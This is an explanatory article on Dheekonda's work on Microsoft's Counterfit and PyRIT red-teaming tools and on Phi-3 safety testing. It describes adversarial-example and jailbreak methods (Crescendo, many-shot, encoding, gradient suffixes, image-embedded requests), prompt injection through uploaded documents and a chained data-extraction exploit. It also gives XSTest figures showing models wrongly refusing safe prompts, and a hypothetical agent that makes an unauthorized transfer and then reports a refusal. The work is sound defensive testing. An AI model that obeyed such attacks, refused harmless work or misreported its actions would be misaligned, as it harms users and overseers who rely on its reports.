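# Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, PyRIT and the automation of AI red teaming

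## Early work at Microsoft on attacks against classifiers (2021 to 2023)

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda is a security engineer who builds software for attacking AI systems, so that their operators can find weaknesses before attackers do. At Microsoft he worked on two open-source tools, Counterfit (2021), which attacks classifiers, and PyRIT (2024), which attacks generative AI. He then moved to Dreadnode, a security company, where he co-wrote *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), which proposes that a human set the goal in plain language and an AI agent assemble the attacks. Each step automated more of the testing, so his work is a good case for studying how much of it software can do.

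The public record of Dheekonda's career is short. He has a master's degree in computer science from Purdue University, and at Microsoft he worked in the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team and then in the AI Red Team. An RSA Conference speaker biography describes the earlier Microsoft post, but it is undated and doesn't show when he changed jobs. In May 2026 Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* called him co-creator of both Counterfit and PyRIT, though large teams did most of the Microsoft work.

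### What AI red teaming is

AI red teaming means testing an AI system for security and safety failures by acting as an attacker or a careless user would. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer security specialists borrowed it for staged break-ins. The model or application being tested is called the target.

Views at Microsoft on how far AI red teaming differs from ordinary security testing have varied between people and over time. Will Pearce, who led the red team in the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group in 2021, played down the difference in *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, an episode of the Microsoft podcast Security Unlocked. In his account, a model is a file on a server that people reach through a website, so the usual skills for breaking into servers and websites still apply. AI red teamers add knowledge of how to alter an input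 to get a chosen output.

Two years later, in an August 2023 post, Microsoft distinguished AI red teaming from traditional red teaming much more sharply. Its AI red team looks for harmful content and unfair treatment as well as security holes. It also plays ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, while a traditional red team plays only adversaries. And it repeats its attempts, since a generative model may give a good answer on the first try and a bad one on the second. I doubt the two accounts conflict, but the targets had changed. Pearce spent much of his time on classifiers, while the 2023 post uses Bing Chat as a main example.

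A safety benchmark, unlike red teaming, is a fixed set of test questions with fixed marking, which developers run in the same way on many models to compare the scores. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper with Dheekonda among its 26 authors, points out that such a dataset can measure only the harms that somebody has already defined. Red teamers look for harms that nobody has defined yet, and as a result two red teaming exercises rarely give comparable numbers.

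### How Counterfit works

Counterfit attacks classifiers, which are models that assign an input a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or fraud or not fraud. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team began with ordinary security flaws and ways to fool classifiers.

Academics had published many attack algorithms, but they were spread across separate code libraries, most of which handled only one or two kinds of data. Pearce had text, images, audio and tables to test. He told Security Unlocked that writing a new script for every attack did not scale and that he wanted one tool instead of five. So he wrapped the existing libraries in a single command-line program, with an interface like those of the hacking tools he knew from his earlier work on networks.

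Microsoft released the program as open source in May 2021. The announcement came with a survey of 28 organisations, 25 of which reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. (Microsoft's 2023 post dates Counterfit to 2020. The public repository dates from 27 April 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, so 2020 can at most be right for the internal scripts.)

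The clearest account of the tool in use comes from outside the company. In Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a security blogger spends a weekend trying to make a home-built image classifier label a plush rabbit as a husky. The steps were these:

1. **Connect the target.** The blogger wrote a short piece of code with two functions. One loads the model and 1,316 sample pictures. The other takes a picture and returns two scores, for "husky" and "not husky". Counterfit needs little more than this, and the second function could just as well call a website.
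2. **Check the starting point.** A test prediction on the rabbit gave 0.02 for husky and 0.98 for not husky, which is correct.
3. **Choose an attack.** The blogger loaded the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the two libraries that Counterfit first wrapped, picked an algorithm named HopSkipJump and looked over its settings, such as the maximum number of rounds.
4. **Run it.** The algorithm alters the picture, sends it to the target, reads the answer and goes round again. Counterfit then saves the pictures from before and after.

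The attack worked, and the blogger found the tool easy and fast. But the rabbit came out heavily distorted, and some of the other attacks crashed.

Not every attack in Microsoft's *Counterfit* works on every target. The documentation gives the example of HopSkipJump, which handles images and tables of numbers, so a user can run it against the sample classifier for handwritten digits but not the one for film reviews.

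Counterfit also logs each input and output during an attack. Pearce cared about this because many machine learning teams kept no logs for security purposes, and defenders can use a record of an attack to build a detector. He acknowledged that the tool does not itself protect a model. A company scans its model, fixes what it can and scans again later, much as it would with a network.

The first release concentrated on evasion, changing an input so that the model gets it wrong. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (December 2021) announced three more kinds of attack. Model inversion reconstructs training data from the model's answers. Model inference works out facts about that data, such as whether it included a particular record. Model extraction copies the model.

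Pearce had carried out an extraction by hand before he joined Microsoft. A commercial spam filter was leaking its scores in email headers, so he and his collaborators sent it the Enron collection, a large public set of corporate emails, and recorded the score for each one. They trained their own model to imitate those scores, then used it to learn which words the filter penalised. The code was spread across about 15 files and several services, and Counterfit was meant to simplify that kind of setup.

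### Open-box and closed-box attacks

In an open-box evasion attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs. In a closed-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers.

Weights make the job much easier. Suppose the classifier gives image *x* its correct label *y*. The attacker wants a change δ, too small for a person to care about, such that *x* + δ gets some other label. With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient of the model's error *L*, which shows for every pixel at once whether making it brighter or darker would push the error up. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the oldest attacks of this kind, then moves all the pixels together in a single step:

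*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here ε is the most that any pixel may change.

Without the weights, the attacker has to find those directions by trial and error. For example, a classifier might sort photographs into cats and foxes and report a probability for each. The attacker starts with a photograph of a cat, slightly changes one pixel at a time, and keeps a change only if the probability of "cat" goes down. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

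| Query | Change tried | Cat | Fox | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.90 | 0.10 | starting point |
| 2 | one pixel slightly brighter | 0.91 | 0.09 | undo |
| 3 | the same pixel slightly darker | 0.88 | 0.12 | keep |
| 4 | a second pixel slightly brighter | 0.86 | 0.14 | keep |
| 5 | a third pixel slightly brighter | 0.87 | 0.13 | undo |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 140 | another pixel slightly darker | 0.49 | 0.51 | stop: the label is now "fox" |

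A person would still see a cat. SimBA, one of the image attacks in Counterfit's list, works in roughly this way.

The method requires access to the probabilities. If the service returns only the word "cat", the attacker cannot tell whether a small change to the picture helped. HopSkipJump needs only the label, though it takes more queries. It starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

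The first Counterfit release left out attacks that need the model's weights, and the December 2021 update added them. It was sensible to start with closed-box attacks, which don't need the weights, because an outsider attacking a commercial service normally doesn't have them.

These attacks leave a trail that can expose them, since an ordinary customer does not send 140 nearly identical photographs of one cat. Dheekonda and Pearce are among the six inventors on two Microsoft patents for detecting an algorithmic attack from the inputs and outputs of a hosted AI system. Patent Leaderboard dates the patents to August 2024 and July 2025. Dheekonda and colleagues describe the approach as training classifiers to spot attack patterns in that traffic without looking inside the model under attack.

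In 2021 Pearce thought that real attackers were not yet paying much attention to machine learning, and he conceded that his team might have misjudged whether they would ever attack it. Later evidence suggests that attackers did target classifiers, but with cruder methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and others of 100 webpages that may have been built to evade a phishing detector. Their creators had cropped images, masked parts of the page and stretched logos, without needing gradients. Algorithmic attacks are still useful for finding out how badly a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to the attacks it will usually face.

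### Credit for the tool, and the early talks

On the podcast, Pearce says he wrote Counterfit about nine months into his job at Microsoft because he needed it. He does not mention Dheekonda in that account. The tool appeared in 2021 at Black Hat Arsenal, the demonstration track of a large security conference, under the title "Counterfit: Attacking Machine Learning in Blackbox Settings". It also had a session at Wild West Hackin' Fest's online event *Deadwood 2021*, and the programme lists Pearce as the session's only presenter.

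Five years later, the reference list in a paper by Dheekonda and colleagues gives Counterfit's authors in a different order: Dheekonda, Pearce, Hyrum Anderson and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. The paper is Dheekonda's own, but Pearce is a co-author, so he presumably did not object. The simplest reading, though not a certain one, is that Pearce wrote the first version and Dheekonda did substantial work on the tool as it grew.

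The same 2026 paper criticizes Counterfit for requiring users to know the families of attack, tune the settings for each type of data and assemble every workflow by hand, and says this shut out non-specialists. Two of the paper's three authors helped make Counterfit, so the criticism deserves some weight, though they are also promoting its replacement. The husky experiment is mixed evidence on this point. One person got a result in a weekend, but that person had built the classifier, could write the connecting code and knew what to do when the picture dimensions came out wrong.

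### Why the method did not carry over to text generators

Microsoft's red team began testing generative AI systems in 2022. When Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, it said Counterfit was still useful for traditional models but "did not meet our needs" for generative ones.

Counterfit already included attacks on text, from a library named TextAttack, and Pearce mentioned using the tool to push language models into rude or racist output. But the search in the table above needs a score to lower and a clear point at which to stop. A classifier of film reviews provides both because it returns a label with a probability, however long the review. A chatbot's reply has no label that can change from right to wrong, so a person or another program has to read the reply and judge it.

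That judgement depends on the setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another. An invented detail is welcome in creative writing but dangerous in a patient summary, and you can't tell from the text alone which case you are looking at. Generative products also vary far more in how they are built. Some are standalone chat windows, while others are part of an existing application with extra tools attached, and a failure can start in any of the parts.

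A typical classifier gives the same scores every time it receives the same picture, so if a score drops after a small change to the picture, the change caused the drop. A chatbot, however, may answer the same prompt differently by chance, so an attacker who rewords a prompt and gets a worse reply cannot tell from one attempt whether the rewording caused it.

Chance also makes failures easy to miss. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful reply one time in 20. A single test will miss the problem 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester has to send the prompt 59 times, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That covers only one prompt and one kind of harm, and it assumes the judge never makes a mistake.

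Researchers later returned to gradients. Dheekonda and colleagues point to 2023 work by Zou and others, who used them to find strings of characters that break a language model's safety training when a user adds them to a request. The attack supplies the missing score by choosing how the reply should begin and measuring the probability the model assigns to that beginning. It requires access to the weights of at least one model, although the resulting strings often work on others.

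Microsoft's team instead wrote one-off scripts for each new generative system, and those scripts grew into PyRIT. Counterfit's repository was last updated at about the same time, on 4 October 2023, according to a March 2025 check by Ecosyste.ms.

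## How PyRIT works and how it has grown (2024 to 2026)

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, on 22 February 2024 to help red teams manage the large number of tests they have to run. To find one kind of failure, such as violent content, in one part of a product, such as its chat window, a red team has to try several strategies several times each. It then has to repeat the process for every other harm, and for images, audio and video. Microsoft described doing this by hand as "exceedingly tedious and slow".

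The announcement's main evidence is a single exercise on one of Microsoft's Copilot AI assistants. The team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and had PyRIT score the replies, all in hours instead of weeks. This evidence is anecdotal, since Microsoft did not publish the comparison behind "weeks", the number of failures found, or the accuracy of the automatic scores. A big time saving is plausible because a program sends prompts much faster than a person can type them, but the figure doesn't measure the work of deciding which weaknesses to look for.

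Microsoft's testers used automation for routine work and to locate areas of likely risk, which a person then explored. They also kept probing by hand for blind spots, and Microsoft did not present PyRIT as a replacement for people. Bullwinkel and colleagues later described a move from fully manual probing to red teaming "supported by automation".

### The parts of PyRIT

The February announcement listed five parts: datasets, targets, scorers, attack strategies and memory. Converters became a central part of the design within a few releases. The orchestrator carries out an attack strategy, and Microsoft now calls it an "attack" in the documentation.

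| Part | Job | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | supplies goals, prompts and templates | public jailbreak templates, academic test sets |
| Converter | rewrites a prompt before it goes out | translation, encoding, text laid over an image |
| Target | receives the prompt | a chat model, a web application, a storage account |
| Scorer | judges the reply | a language model answering a yes/no question, a content filter, a person |
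| Memory | records prompts, replies and scores | a local SQLite database, a shared Azure SQL database |
| Orchestrator | runs the other parts in order | a single-turn batch, a multi-turn attack |

In the simplest case, the orchestrator takes a prompt from a dataset, runs it through the converters, sends the result to the target and passes the reply to a scorer. Users can swap any part for another of the same kind or for a placeholder, such as a converter that changes nothing.

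Converters can be stacked, so one might translate a request and the next encode the translation. The idea is that safety training may cover a plain request but miss the same request in an unusual form that the model can still read.

The target can be something other than a model, such as a storage account. To test for prompt injection, an orchestrator can upload a document with hidden instructions to the account, then prompt an AI assistant to read the document. A scorer checks whether the assistant followed the instructions.

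Many chat models need the earlier messages again with each new one, so PyRIT must look up the conversation in its memory before continuing it. Teams can also use these records to resend old prompts to a new version of a product or to score old replies again with a better scorer.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

A single-turn attack sends one message and scores one reply, though the message can be elaborate. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, it contains a long made-up dialogue in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, followed by the real request.

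A multi-turn attack reacts to the target's replies. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Both come from published research, as does PAIR, a simpler method in which one model repeatedly refines its prompt. In version 0.5.2, PyRIT's developers rebuilt PAIR as a special case of Tree of Attacks.

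In its announcement, Microsoft described single-turn attacks as faster and multi-turn attacks as closer to what a real adversary does. If the scorer is a language model, a single-turn attempt takes two model calls, one to the target and one to the scorer. A ten-turn attempt takes up to 30, because an attacker model also writes each message.

### One loop, played against Gandalf

Gandalf is an online game from Lakera, a security company, in which a chatbot guards a password and the player tries to persuade it to reveal the password. Microsoft included a Gandalf demonstration in the first release. The steps below follow PyRIT's design, but the details are invented, including the password, "lantern".

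1. **The attacker model proposes a message.** The orchestrator gives a language model the goal and instructions for playing the attacker. The model writes a message that asks for the password outright.
2. **A converter rewrites it.** This one translates the message into French.
3. **The target replies.** Gandalf declines, in French. A second converter translates the reply back into English, which PyRIT has allowed since version 0.3.0.
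4. **The scorer judges.** Another language model receives the reply with the question of whether it reveals the password. The answer is no, with the reason that the chatbot refused.
5. **The verdict shapes the next message.** The attacker model receives the reply and the verdict. Its next message drops the direct request and asks for a riddle about the word, and the orchestrator returns to step 2.

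The loop ends when the scorer returns yes or the conversation reaches its turn limit. A person chooses the goal, models, converters and turn limit, and the software runs the loop.

### When the scorer is wrong

The whole loop depends on step 4. If Gandalf gives a false password, such as "marble", a scorer that only checks whether the reply contains a password will count it as a success. The loop then stops, and the log records a false success. The scorer can just as easily miss a real one. If Gandalf writes a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the real password, "lantern", the scorer might not detect it. The attacker model then abandons an approach that worked, and the log records a failed attack.

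The risk of a false success grows with each turn, because the loop stops the first time the scorer reports success. If every attempt fails but the scorer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking each one a success, the chance of at least one false success in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Scoring errors also matter in large single-turn batches like the Copilot one. Suppose 50 of 5,000 prompts (1%) draw a harmful reply. A scorer that catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will report about 293 failures. Only 45 of those are real, and the apparent failure rate is nearly 6% instead of 1%. A person can still review 293 replies much faster than 5,000, so the tool is useful for finding problems even with a mediocre scorer. But you couldn't trust the percentage without knowing the scorer's error rates, which Microsoft did not give for the Copilot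 exercise.

Gandalf is unusually easy to score because the game confirms or rejects each guess, and version 0.4.0 of PyRIT included a scorer made for it. Most harms have no such check, and the change lists in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* show the developers repeatedly working on scoring. In version 0.3.0, they adjusted the rating-scale scorers to reduce false positives. In version 0.6.0, they began giving scorers the original task by default to improve accuracy. They also added scorers that leave the decision to a person.

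Azure's content filter sometimes reported a blocked message with error code 400 and sometimes with 500. Until version 0.8.0, PyRIT treated only code 400 as a block, so for some users a successful block showed up as a software error.

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including work on Copilots and the Phi-3 models. That month the team published a paper describing the tool's design, with a proof-of-concept experiment and a case study. The 100 operations are good evidence that professional testers found PyRIT worth using. But the paper's description and examples can't show that it finds more than a skilled person would in the same time. That would require a comparison of the two on the same target, with the results checked by hand.

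### Who built PyRIT

Gary Lopez is most likely PyRIT's creator. Microsoft's announcement and his RSA Conference speaker biography both credit him with the project. The announcement lists Richard Lundeen, Roman Lutz, Dheekonda and Amanda Minnich under engineering. Lopez is the first of 20 authors on the October 2024 paper, and Dheekonda is the fifth.

The contributors rank differently by number of commits (saved changes) to the public code. In Ecosyste.ms' *pyrit*, from about May 2025, an account belonging to Lundeen has the most, with 164 of 608. Lutz has 100, Nina Chikanov 45 and Dheekonda 44, while an account named Gary, presumably Lopez's, has seven. These counts are consistent with the claim that Lopez created PyRIT, because the project began as private scripts in 2022 and the counts cover only the public repository. Commits also vary a lot in size.

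Dheekonda's most distinctive contribution was to PyRIT's memory. He added what the change list calls "scalable and efficient memory" in version 0.1.2, which moved PyRIT's records from a JSON file to a DuckDB database. He later added support for a central database on Azure, so a team could store its results in one place. He also worked on error handling, targets that accept images, and labels for sorting results, and he published versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.2. His last listed changes are in version 0.6.0.

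Help Net Security's description of Dheekonda as a "co-creator" of PyRIT is fair in the sense that he was one of the handful of engineers who turned it into a usable public tool, but generous if it means that he started the project with Lopez.

Talks about PyRIT do little to settle the matter. In *Using PyRIT as a Bug Hunter*, Lundeen (2025) describes presenting the tool with two colleagues, neither of them Dheekonda, to people hunting for bugs in Microsoft's AI products. The guests on Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* were Lutz and Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations. A session at BlueHat India 2024, a Microsoft security conference, covered combining attacks from research papers and using them against many different models, but the entry in Thinkst's *PyRIT* (2024) leaves the speaker's name blank.

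### From version 0.1 to version 1.2

PyRIT grew mostly by adding other people's attacks and test sets. Version 0.2.0 added support for images, audio and prompt injection through documents. Version 0.3.0 added 13 converters, and version 0.4.0 added PAIR, Tree of Attacks and Crescendo. Version 0.5.0 added a dozen more converters, about as many public datasets, and the gradient method by Zou and others, which brought back the open-box approach from the classifier years as one option among many. A guide published with version 0.6.0 explains how to send a million prompts.

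Version 0.10.0 was a large rewrite. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, earlier versions had confused prompts with objectives. An objective might be to get an offensive joke, while a prompt might ask for it through a story about a dead grandmother who used to tell such jokes. The distinction affects the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. If a tester tries 50 prompts for one objective and one works, the rate is 2% when counted by prompt and 100% when counted by objective.

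Version 1.0.0 followed on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. The new design keeps attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers in registries, catalogues that a program can search. Version 1.0.0 also adopted some techniques from garak, an older open-source scanner. Rubinlake reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, though download counts include automatic installations and are a poor measure of the number of users.

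PyRIT's current version on 4 December 2026 was 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes three ways to use the tool: a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface named CoPyRIT for exploring a system by hand, and the original Python framework for building custom attacks. The tool connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others, and it can operate a web application through a browser. Microsoft's *PyRIT* doesn't give the total number of converters or datasets.

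In 2026 Dheekonda, by then at Dreadnode, still said PyRIT stood out for how easily users can extend it. But Dheekonda and colleagues class it, like garak, as a tool that an operator has to configure and run.

### How well PyRIT tests AI agents

PyRIT's designers had chatbots in mind, but an agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, examined this problem with the OWASP AI Exchange, a security community, in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, published on 15 June 2026.

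The central gap is that PyRIT can't detect an agent's tool calls by itself. If a tester tells an agent to make a bank transfer that it has no authority to make, PyRIT can record and score the agent's reply, but not check whether the agent contacted the bank. It would pass an agent that made the transfer and then wrote a refusal, and fail one that claimed to have made a transfer it had no means of making. This is the wrong-scorer problem again, except that even a scorer that understood the text perfectly would get these cases wrong.

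The Alliance found the same limit with an agent's internal state. A tester can try to plant a false memory and read the next reply, but can't check whether the memory was saved. The evaluation also found no support for testing several agents that work together, and no built-in way to detect when an agent's behaviour drifts over a long task. Users could fill some of these gaps by writing their own code to connect PyRIT to an agent's logs.

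Expertise is another obstacle. Many models refuse to write attack prompts, so the user has to find one that will, and the quality of both attacks and scores depends on that choice. Slides from Microsoft's Ignite conference on Speaker Deck list among PyRIT's drawbacks that users must bring their own seed prompts and attacker model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that Microsoft's red team used PyRIT with uncensored versions of models as powerful as GPT-4, which outsiders can't normally get. The team's experience of the tool may therefore be better than most users can expect.

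The structural findings are convincing because they follow from PyRIT's design, but the rest of the evaluation is weaker. The Cloud Security Alliance does not name the version it tested. Its sample scripts use both a scorer that Microsoft replaced in version 0.2.0 and a multi-turn orchestrator interface that Microsoft added in version 0.5.0, so they probably don't match any single release. It also describes the built-in targets as limited to Azure, OpenAI and generic web connections, although PyRIT had supported several others since 2024. It rates PyRIT's support for testing agents at 80% for prompts and 40% for whole systems without explaining how it arrived at either number.

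An appendix gives apparent results of 18 refusals in 20 attempts to plant false memories and 19 refusals in 20 attempts to misuse tools. These figures are probably sample output, because the same appendix lists running the tests as a next step. Even if the figures were real, 20 attempts would be too few to show that the plan's target of fewer than 5% successful attacks had been met, since even a run with no successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

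Version 1.0.0 came out less than six weeks after the evaluation. Microsoft's overview of version 1.2.1 does not mention tracking tool calls or an agent's state, but the overview is short, and Microsoft may have closed these gaps without mentioning it there. Users can still write a custom target that reports an agent's actions along with its replies, which would give a scorer better evidence than text alone.

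## What red teaming found in Phi-3 and in 100 products (2024 to 2025)

The most detailed public account of PyRIT in use is about Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft released in April 2024. The smallest can run on a smartphone. Microsoft trained the models for safety through a "break-fix cycle", in which it repeatedly red teamed a model, trained it on the failures found and tested it again. Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues report in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) that the cycle cut harmful output by 75% on average.

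Dheekonda is listed 22nd of the paper's 31 named contributors and 10th of the 17 from the AI Red Team. The paper does not list individual contributions, so credit for its results belongs to the teams.

### The break-fix cycle, stage by stage

1. **Curate the data.** The developers started with public safety datasets and improved them, for example by having GPT-4 write new answers.
2. **Train the model.** They mixed the safety data with ordinary training data and used it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.
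3. **Evaluate.** They trained several candidates on different mixes of data, ran automated safety tests on each and checked that general quality had not dropped. The best candidates went to the red team.
4. **Red team.** The AI Red Team, which worked independently of the training team, attacked the candidates.
5. **Turn failures into data.** The developers used the results of the tests and attacks to identify weak spots, then built new datasets to fix them.

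If a candidate model refuses a plain request for a phishing email but writes one when the request is encoded, the developers could add encoded requests, each paired with a refusal, to the next round of training.

### How the red team tested Phi-3

The red team spent six weeks on the models and covered 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, phishing and election misinformation. It imitated low-skilled attackers, who simply ask for harmful content, and intermediate ones, who use well-known tricks to get around the safety training.

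| | Single-turn | Multi-turn (five or eight turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled attacker | direct requests in English | GPT-4 plays the attacker, through PyRIT |
| Intermediate attacker | the same requests, encoded or placed inside public jailbreaks | people escalate in small steps, or get the model used to saying yes first |

PyRIT automated three of these four combinations. People carried out the intermediate multi-turn attacks by hand.

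PyRIT also scored the replies, and the red team checked the scores and corrected them where necessary, so scoring errors are much less of a concern in this exercise. Haider and colleagues do not say how many scores needed correcting. That number would have shown how far other users can trust the scorers.

### What the 75% figure measures

The 75% figure compares the Phi-3 models before and after the cycle. The developers gave both versions a set of the red team's own prompts and compared the shares of harmful replies. The figure is a relative reduction, so falls from 40% to 10% and from 4% to 1% would both count as 75%.

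The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) published an earlier before-and-after chart for the smallest model. It warns that the chart's percentages are inflated because the red team was trying to make the model fail. An ordinary user would see harmful replies much less often.

The developers may also have trained on the test prompts. They built some of the training data from the red team's feedback, then measured progress on the red team's prompts, and the paper does not say whether they kept those prompts out of training. If they didn't, part of the improvement may not carry over to new attacks.

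The chart also doesn't show that repetition helped, because it compares models before the cycle with models after several rounds and leaves out models after just one. Haider and colleagues say that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically can, which is plausible because each round can uncover unknown failures.

Microsoft's automated benchmarks show more mixed results. GPT-4 plays a hostile user and also rates the severity of each reply from 0 to 7. The paper gives no "before" scores for these tests, so the nearest comparison is with Phi-2, the previous model in the family. When GPT-4 asked the models to continue harmful text, 2.9% of Phi-2's replies scored 3 or higher, against 0.7% for Phi-3-mini, a reduction of about three quarters. In the jailbreak test, the share of replies with any harm fell by less than a fifth, from 15.0% for Phi-2 to 12.3% for Phi-3-mini.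 The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in size and training data, but it suggests that the benefit varied a lot by type of attack.

### Wrongful refusals

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Haider and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a public set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as one asking how to "kill" a computer program.

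| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Phi-3-mini wrongly refused 58 of the 250 safe prompts, which is a lot for a general assistant. The paper describes a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. However, Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts. The paper says Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, but Llama 3 wrongly refused six safe prompts, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium. Many of Phi-3's wrongful refusals were therefore probably avoidable.

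The paper has no XSTest results from before the cycle, so nobody can tell from it how many of these refusals the cycle caused.

Haider and colleagues also acknowledge that no single set of metrics can capture all of a model's risks, and that the red team did little testing in languages with less training data. They say the models could still produce offensive or false content, and that replies could deteriorate in very long chats. They advise developers who build on Phi-3 to test their own products and add safeguards such as content filters.

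### What later Phi models kept

Microsoft kept the basic method for at least the next generation. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the same red team tested Phi-4 for two weeks, and the developers responded to its findings with more safety training. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) calls its approach "almost identical" to Phi-3's. The developers' main change was to machine-translate the safety data into more languages and check the translations.

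By March 2026, Microsoft's published account of its safety work had changed. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training and automated red teaming on Azure, but does not mention a human red team or repeated rounds. Microsoft may have used both without reporting it. The automated tests found unsafe output in 1.4% of cases with text input and 4.5% with images. These rates are not comparable with the Phi-3 results because the prompts were different. The Phi-3 results are also dated, since they describe small models from 2024.

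### From one model family to 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper on red teaming 100 products is much broader and less detailed. By October 2024, they had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. (The PyRIT paper of the same month refers to more than 100 operations, but that figure may be a count of products.) Dheekonda is 12th of the 26 authors, and the conclusions are those of the whole team.

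The paper draws eight lessons and describes five cases. Its evidence is operators' reports from one company, chosen for publication by the authors, with no failure rates or control group. Such reports can establish that a failure is possible and explain how it happened, which is enough for other developers to check their own products for it. But they can't show how common the failure is, or that one way of testing finds more than another.

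The lack of rates is partly deliberate. Microsoft describes red teaming as the first step in identifying harms, with separate work afterwards to measure and manage them. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends combining red teaming with field testing to learn whether weaknesses appear in regular use.

The red team describes every test with the same scheme. Here it is for a vision language model, which takes an image and some text and replies in text:

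| Part | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| System | the model or application under test | the vision language model |
| Actor | the person the red team imitates | a user with bad intentions |
| Technique | the method of attack | placing the forbidden request in the image instead of the text box |
| Weakness | the flaw that makes the attack possible | insufficient safety training |
| Impact | the resulting harm | content that could help someone commit a crime |

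The actor can also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions.

A shared format is useful because testers disagree about the basics. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment of red teaming, and warns that it may sometimes be more for show than for protection. When a test is described in the shared format, readers can at least check whether it involves a realistic attacker and a real harm.

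### Simple attacks are often enough

The vision model usually refused harmful requests in the text prompt but often complied when the same kind of request was in the image. The attack didn't require access to the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to support one of their main lessons, that you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system.

They also describe an operation that combined several simple steps. The testers prompted an application in a language with little training data to discover the names of its internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and the script extracted private user data. Each step exploited a different part of the product, and searching only for the perfect prompt to the model would have missed most of them.

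Results from the Phi models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger multilingual model. It resisted common jailbreaks, but people could get harmful content from it through role-play over several turns. For Phi-4, the red team used the gradient method of Zou and others to compute attack strings on Phi-3-medium. The strings did not work on Phi-4, but Phi-4 also held up well against simple jailbreaks, encodings and multi-turn attacks, so this result doesn't show that simple methods work better. It was also a weak test of the gradient method, because an attacker with Phi-4's weights could compute the strings on Phi-4 itself.

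The cases show that simple attacks can cause serious failures and are easy enough for almost anyone to try, so it makes sense for a red team to start with them. But the cases do not show that gradient attacks are redundant, since the paper does not compare the two on the same target with the same budget.

Another lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people use it, because choosing a simple attack well depends on both. A small model may be safe from encoded requests only because it can't decode them, while a larger model can decode them and is also better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

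Another lesson is that language models amplify old security risks and add new ones. One AI application for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video that caused the server to send requests to Microsoft's internal systems. This was a familiar kind of security flaw and didn't involve the language model. One of the new risks is prompt injection, which arises because models can't reliably tell instructions from the data they are reading.

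### Automation widens coverage

The lesson on automation is that it can help a red team cover more of the possible risks. None of the five cases compares automated testing with manual testing, so the best evidence for this lesson comes from the Phi-3 operation, where Microsoft reports that the red team generated, sent and scored over a thousand prompts.

A few people could have typed the thousand prompts in six weeks, so automation helps more with repeating them. The red team ran the same tests on models from Google, Meta and Mistral for comparison, and it had to test new Phi-3 candidates after each round of training. Sending 1,000 prompts to three Phi-3 models and three competitors produces 6,000 replies, and each new round adds thousands more.

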